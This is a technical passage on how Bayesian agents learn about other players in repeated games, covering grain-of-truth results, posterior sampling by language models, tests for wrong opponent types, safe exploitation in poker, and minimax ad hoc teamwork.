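*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers the set of policies a program can carry out with such an oracle. It proves that the set contains the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior over it that a program can approximate from below. If such a prior gives every policy in the set positive probability, an agent using it has a grain of truth even when the other agents are equally powerful Bayesian planners. By Nachbar's theorem, the set can't also be diverse in his sense for games like matching pennies. Some of its randomising policies have no deterministic counterpart in the set, because no program can turn the oracle's random answers into fixed ones.

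No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it is right. But the program can't determine when its answer is right, so a player who has to move can't be sure of having the right answer by then.

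All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that the 2025 paper calls critical and hard to justify. For example, one reflective oracle predicts that all drivers keep left and another that they all keep right. Both oracles are consistent, but two drivers who use different ones may collide head-on. Sharing an oracle thus brings back some of the prior coordination that Nachbar objected to.

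The 2025 paper suggests studying how the problem relates to self-prediction, in which an agent also predicts its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a framework for multi-agent learning that treats the agent as part of the world it predicts.

### Posterior samplers and Nash play

Kalai and Lehrer's players calculate exact best responses to their whole belief, which language models don't do. Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that language models behave more like posterior samplers, and extends the theorem to them.

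Posterior sampling gives up some expected return compared with a best response to the whole belief. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Kang shows that the loss is at most

$$D=1-\sum_\theta b(\theta)^2$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the belief differ. With two types at 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The loss disappears as the belief settles. Types that call for the same response do no harm, so the belief doesn't have to separate them.

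Kang proves that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The game is not one in which M* is below m for every player, which excludes matching pennies.
- Each player considers a finite list of policies that includes the other's true policy.
- The belief eventually concentrates on that policy, or on others that call for the same responses.
- Each player carries out the plan that it selects.

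The second assumption is of the kind Nachbar questioned. The other player is also a sampler, so its true policy is the entire procedure of updating a belief, drawing a type and responding. A list of simple rules such as tit-for-tat does not normally contain that procedure. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also does not guarantee a high return. A posterior sampler that provokes a grim trigger ends up in permanent mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium.

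Kang tested three ways of choosing actions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open language model. The "Base" agent chose its next action directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. The "SCoT" agent predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to it. The "PS-BR" agent attributed one policy from a list to the opponent, simulated several policies of its own against it, and used the one that did best.

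There were five repeated games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they were:

- Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes
- Promo, where two sellers choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war
- Samaritan, where one player decides whether to help and the other whether to work
- Lemons, where a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it

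Each setting had 20 runs. A game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

The first measure counted an action pair as a success if it belonged to a one-round Nash equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium. All three agents scored 100 per cent in every game, except that Base scored 0 in Lemons. This test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count.

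For the second measure, the prompt described one cooperative plan and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. The table shows how often play matched that plan. In the last three columns, the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private rewards.

| Game | Base, known payoffs | SCoT, known payoffs | PS-BR, known payoffs | Base, unknown payoffs | SCoT, unknown payoffs | PS-BR, unknown payoffs |
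|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promo | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The difference between the agents is large and consistent. An agent that looks only one move ahead has little reason to keep up cooperation that benefits it later, whereas PS-BR compares whole plans. But PS-BR uses a simulation procedure for this comparison, so its scores don't show that the language model could do it alone.

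The experiment's design largely supplied the agents with a grain of truth, so it does not test whether learning agents can acquire one. Both players were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so a prompt that told each to expect cooperation was likely to be correct about the other. When payoffs were unknown, the list of possible payoff tables included the true one. The experiment tested only self-play, and no agent faced a different model or an opponent whose policy was missing from its list.

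## How can an agent guard against a wrong prior?

The two drivers in Chicken found out that their lists were wrong because each saw moves that no type on its list could have produced. An agent often gets no such signal. If its types allow for accidents, every action has some probability under every type, so Bayes' rule keeps producing a belief even when every type predicts badly.

### When every type is wrong

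Suppose an agent again tests for an unconditional cooperator in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9. It assigns a 20 per cent probability to a cooperator and 80 per cent to tit-for-tat, and assumes that each type's intended move flips 5 per cent of the time. The real opponent is a grim trigger, a type the agent's prior leaves out. The agent defects in round one and cooperates in round two while it waits for the response. The grim trigger defects in round two, just as tit-for-tat would, so the agent's belief in tit-for-tat rises to 0.987 and it goes back to cooperating.

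From then on, both types predict cooperation with probability 0.95, but the grim trigger defects every time. Each failed prediction counts equally against both types, so the belief stays at 0.987. The agent earns 5 points in total. It would have earned 30 by never defecting and 14 by always defecting.

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list. When their predictions differ, the belief tends to concentrate on the type closest to the real policy in KL divergence, even if that type is far from it. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a belief concentrated on one type shows only that the agent has discarded the others.

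An opponent that knows the agent's list of types can also exploit it. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies, winning a point when the coins match and losing one when they differ. It considers two types equally likely, one that shows heads 60 per cent of the time and one that shows tails 60 per cent of the time. The opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After each heads, the agent favours the first type and plays heads, but the opponent shows tails. The counts are then level, so the agent has no preference and breaks even on average in the next round. Overall, it loses an average of half a point per round, whereas it would break even on average by tossing a fair coin.

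### Wrong types that do no harm

A wrong type matters only if it changes what the agent does. Albrecht and colleagues study this in tasks where the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. They compare an ideal version of the game, in which the agent always knows the other agents' types, with the real version, in which it relies on its list of possible types and its belief over them. They call the list optimal if, for every t, the agent is as likely to finish within t steps in the real version as in the ideal one.

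They prove that a list is optimal if a probabilistic bisimulation links the two versions. This is a way of sorting the states into groups that meets three conditions:

- The two versions start in the same group.
- Finished states never share a group with unfinished ones.
- From any two states in the same group, the two versions have the same probability of moving into each group.

The other agents follow their true policies in both versions, so only the agent's own choices can make the probabilities differ. If a driver's true probability of yielding is 0.9 but the type's is 0.7, the error is harmless as long as the agent would pull out at either value.

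In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent must choose the same action as a player who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list of possible player types contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each of which is wrong about half the time. Both correctly predict right in round two, so the agent finishes by then. An agent that knew the true type would finish in round one, so this list guarantees completion but isn't optimal. If the list contains only a player who alternates starting with right, the agent picks the wrong side in every round and always expects to finish in the next one. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical, and propose adding a model that learns from the other player's actual moves and gradually gains most of the probability in the agent's belief.

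Existing model-checking programs can verify a bisimulation efficiently. But the check requires the true types, so a designer can use it only before play and against known policies. It also doesn't cover tasks where the agent earns rewards along the way.

### Testing a type during play

To find out during play whether a type is wrong, the agent needs a measure that doesn't depend on the other types. Albrecht and colleagues use a statistical test. To compute one of their scores, the agent divides the probability that the type gave to each observed action by the probability of the type's most likely action in that round, then averages the ratios. A tit-for-tat player with 5 per cent accidents would score about 0.95 against its own type. The grim trigger in the example scores 0.24 after ten rounds.

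To decide whether a score is too low, the agent uses the type to generate artificial action sequences for the same history. It compares their scores with the real sequence's score, fits a curve to the differences that chance alone would produce, and rejects the type if a difference as large as the real one would be very unlikely under that curve. Albrecht and colleagues set the threshold for this probability at 0.01.

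The first experiments applied the test to players whose action probabilities change randomly from step to step, regardless of what anyone does. They covered 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with the correct type and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in close to 100 per cent of steps, even with 20 possible actions. A score based only on how often each action occurred was very poor at detecting wrong types, because all these players look alike on average. Fifty artificial sequences were enough, and each test took less than 10 milliseconds.

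The results were weaker for adaptive players, which came from the same three generators as in the study of priors. The test usually accepted correct types but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. A wrong type may differ from the true one only in situations that the agent's own play never produces. For example, an agent that always cooperates can't tell grim trigger from tit-for-tat with any test. When the agent acted randomly, the test rejected many more wrong types, especially among the decision trees, but random play can lower the agent's payoff.

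A rejection also doesn't tell the agent what to do next. Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying other types or falling back on minimax play.

### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

An agent can instead decide in advance how much to risk on its belief. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, work out the tradeoff for matching pennies. The agent plays a best response to its belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If it correctly believes that the opponent always shows heads, it wins λ points per round on average, 1 − λ less than the best possible. If the opponent actually always shows tails, it loses λ on average, 1 + λ less than the best possible. Li and colleagues prove that any strategy that falls at most 1 − λ short when the belief is right must risk falling at least 1 + λ short when it is wrong.

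Other games offer better terms. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response for two-player zero-sum games. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model θ̂ with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\,p\,U(\pi,\hat\theta)+(1-p)\min_{\theta}U(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

Here U is the agent's expected return. With p = 0 the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it plays a best response to the model. A policy's exploitability is the value of the game, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees, minus the policy's worst-case return. Johanson and colleagues prove that the agent's policy earns at least as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable.

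They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against seven poker programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a player who always folds loses 750. The last column averages over the seven programs other than the target, including the near-equilibrium one. They chose p to keep each restricted response's exploitability near 100.

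| Target | Strategy | Against the target | Against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti4 | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |
| S1399 | Best response | 118 | −30 |
| S1399 | Restricted Nash response | 112 | 50 |
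| S1399 | Near-equilibrium | 68 | 54 |

The restricted responses avoid most of the losses that a wrong model causes, and against S1399 they win almost as much as a best response does. But in all three cases, the near-equilibrium program did better than the restricted response against the programs that the response was not designed for. In another test, an agent that switched among four restricted responses based on its results won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition programs it had no model of. An agent that switched among four best responses did poorly against them.

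The probability p doesn't directly limit the loss. In matching pennies with a model that always shows heads, the restricted response is a fair coin for every p below one half and "always heads" for every p above it. The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) therefore measures each policy's exploitability before using it. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole match to at most 5 per cent. It then models the smallest difference consistent with the evidence, computes restricted responses for several values of p, and plays one only if its exploitability is within a fixed limit. A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss per hand above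 that limit.

In Leduc hold'em, this agent won 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for enough evidence to justify a full switch. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response, based on the same evidence, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. In a larger version of the game, short matches gave the agent too little evidence to confirm any weakness. The agent's method also requires a game small enough to compute an exact best response to every candidate policy.

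### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard for repeated zero-sum games: the agent must earn at least the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent does. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), their algorithms keep a running total k of "gifts" from the opponent's mistakes. In one version of the rule,

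$$k_{t+1}=k_t+U(\pi_t,o_t)-v$$

where v is the value of one round and U(π_t, o_t) is the expected payoff of the agent's policy against the action it saw. In each round the agent plays the best response to its model among policies with exploitability of at most k.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, to pass, which concedes a point. After one pass, k is 1 and the agent can risk one point on a prediction. If it expects rock and plays paper, but the opponent plays scissors, k returns to 0 and the agent goes back to equilibrium play.

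Ordinary rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies contain no gifts, because an equilibrium player earns 0 on average against every action. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 100 times in a row, a safe agent still picks heads or tails with equal probability and earns 0 on average, while a best response would win 100 points.

In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues consider this standard too strict for large games, where even a player who isn't trying to exploit anyone can only approximate an equilibrium. They propose a looser standard, adaptation safety, which requires that adapting not make the agent more exploitable.

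### Planning for the worst prior

In cooperative and mixed games, the other agents are rarely out to hurt anyone, so a worst case over all conceivable behaviour is often too pessimistic. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* keeps a list of types but drops the assumption that the agent knows their probabilities. One version maximises the return under the worst possible prior β over the list:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\beta}\sum_{\theta}\beta(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

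The other minimises the largest regret, where regret against θ is the return of a best response to θ minus the agent's own return. The table shows both for the earlier three-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against the defector | Largest regret | Expected return at 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then adapt | 11 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Defect, then adapt | 10 | 3 | 1 | 7.2 |
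| Toss a coin for the first move, then adapt | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Always defect | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5.4 |

An agent can plan for the prior that gives it the lowest return, which puts all its weight on the defector. "Defect, then adapt" and "always defect" do equally well under that prior, although the first earns 3 points more against tit-for-tat. An agent that minimises regret instead chooses the coin toss, which earns only 0.1 points less than the best strategy if the 60–40 prior is correct.

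Using regret instead of return also keeps hopeless partners from dominating the worst-case prior. If every policy scores zero with some partner, the worst prior for return concentrates on that partner, and the agent learns nothing useful. The worst prior for regret does not, because every policy has zero regret against that partner. But calculating regret requires a best response to every type, which takes a lot of computation.

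*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* tests both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earns 4. The agent trained with nine policies and copies of itself, then played with 512 new policies similar to those nine.

| Training objective | Familiar: average return | Familiar: worst return | Familiar: largest regret | New: average return | New: worst return | New: largest regret |
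|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return under a uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Return under the worst prior | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

With familiar partners, each policy is best at what it was trained for. The policy for the worst prior mostly defects because it trained against a defector and never learned how to play with a cooperative partner. Two such players would earn 3 points each, compared with 12 each if they both cooperated, so each would have a regret of 9.

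The paper also proves that a robust policy's worst return changes little if every new partner is close enough to a familiar one. For the new policies in this experiment, the bound allows a loss of up to 11.25 points, which offers little reassurance in a game with a maximum return of 15.

In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, the policy trained for the worst prior averaged 195.7 points, compared with 151.4 for the policy trained for the uniform prior. Their worst returns were 66.0 and 33.6, respectively. However, the worst-prior policy also averaged more with familiar partners, 266.9 against 209.7, even though the uniform-prior policy was trained to maximise that average. Training for the uniform prior must therefore have stopped short of the optimum, so some of the advantage probably comes from more effective training. *ROTATE* (2025) applies the regret objective without a fixed list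 of teammates, by generating competent ones that maximise the agent's regret.

One compromise is to use the prior only to rule out rare types. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study team games such as capture-the-flag, where the defenders know where their flag is and the attackers have only a prior. In one example, the probabilities of three locations shift from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0, 0.05, 0.95). Suppose the attackers can search only one location. The Bayes-optimal choice is the first, which holds the flag 60 per cent of the time before the shift and never after it. Minimising the largest regret over all three locations means searching each with equal probability, which succeeds 33 per cent of the time in both cases. Aggarwal and How minimise the largest regret only over types (here, flag locations) that aren't rare under the original prior. If that excludes the second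 location, the attackers search each of the other two with equal probability and succeed 45 per cent of the time before the shift and 47.5 per cent after it. In their experiments, the method had much better worst-case results than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't protect against a rare type becoming common.

Caution can also fade as evidence accumulates. In Tao and Xu (2026), *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, players are uncertain about their rivals' current types and about the distribution that produces them. They can give bad outcomes extra weight under each uncertainty separately, or combine the two uncertainties into one forecast and then apply the extra weight. Tao and Xu prove that both approaches converge to the equilibrium for the true distribution. The result assumes that everyone sees all the types after each round and that the true distribution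 belongs to a family the players already know. It doesn't cover an agent that never sees its opponent's type or has the wrong family.

### Is a broader prior enough?

A Bayesian can reply that these methods amount to choosing a different prior. A restricted Nash response is a best response to a mixture of the modelled opponent and a hostile one, and a policy that maximises the worst-case return is Bayes-optimal for the worst prior. An agent that is unsure of its list of opponent types could therefore add more types.

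This works well against some fixed opponents. In the grim-trigger example, suppose the agent gives a prior probability of 1 per cent to a flexible type, whose chances of cooperating after the agent cooperates and after it defects are both unknown. After its predictions fail in rounds three to five, the agent gives the flexible type a probability of 87 per cent. It then defects from round six onwards and earns 1 point in every round. After discounting, those rounds are worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 points, which raises its total from 5 to 10.9.

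That is still far below the 30 it would have earned by never defecting, because its first move did the damage. To prevent the test altogether, the prior must give the grim trigger a probability of about 18 per cent, assuming no accidental moves and a chance of an unconditional cooperator still at 20 per cent. Like a safety margin, this more cautious prior has a drawback, because the agent never discovers a cooperator it could have exploited.

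Even with the right prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may not choose the robust policy. In the three-round game, the worst prior for regret gives each type a probability of one half. Under that prior, opening with cooperation, opening with defection and tossing a coin to choose between them all earn 6.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent may choose any of them. Only the coin toss keeps the largest regret at 0.5.

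Adaptive opponents are the hardest to guard against. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* gives an exact method for a Dirichlet prior, which can spread belief over every fixed set of action probabilities. In matching pennies, a uniform Dirichlet prior covers every fixed probability of heads, but the opponent who alternates still wins half a point per round from the agent. The agent can add alternation to its prior, but Nachbar's evil twin can beat any deterministic policy it then adopts. Tossing a fair coin is safe against all of these opponents. A Bayes-optimal agent may do so when heads and tails look equally good, but maximising expected return under its prior never requires it to.
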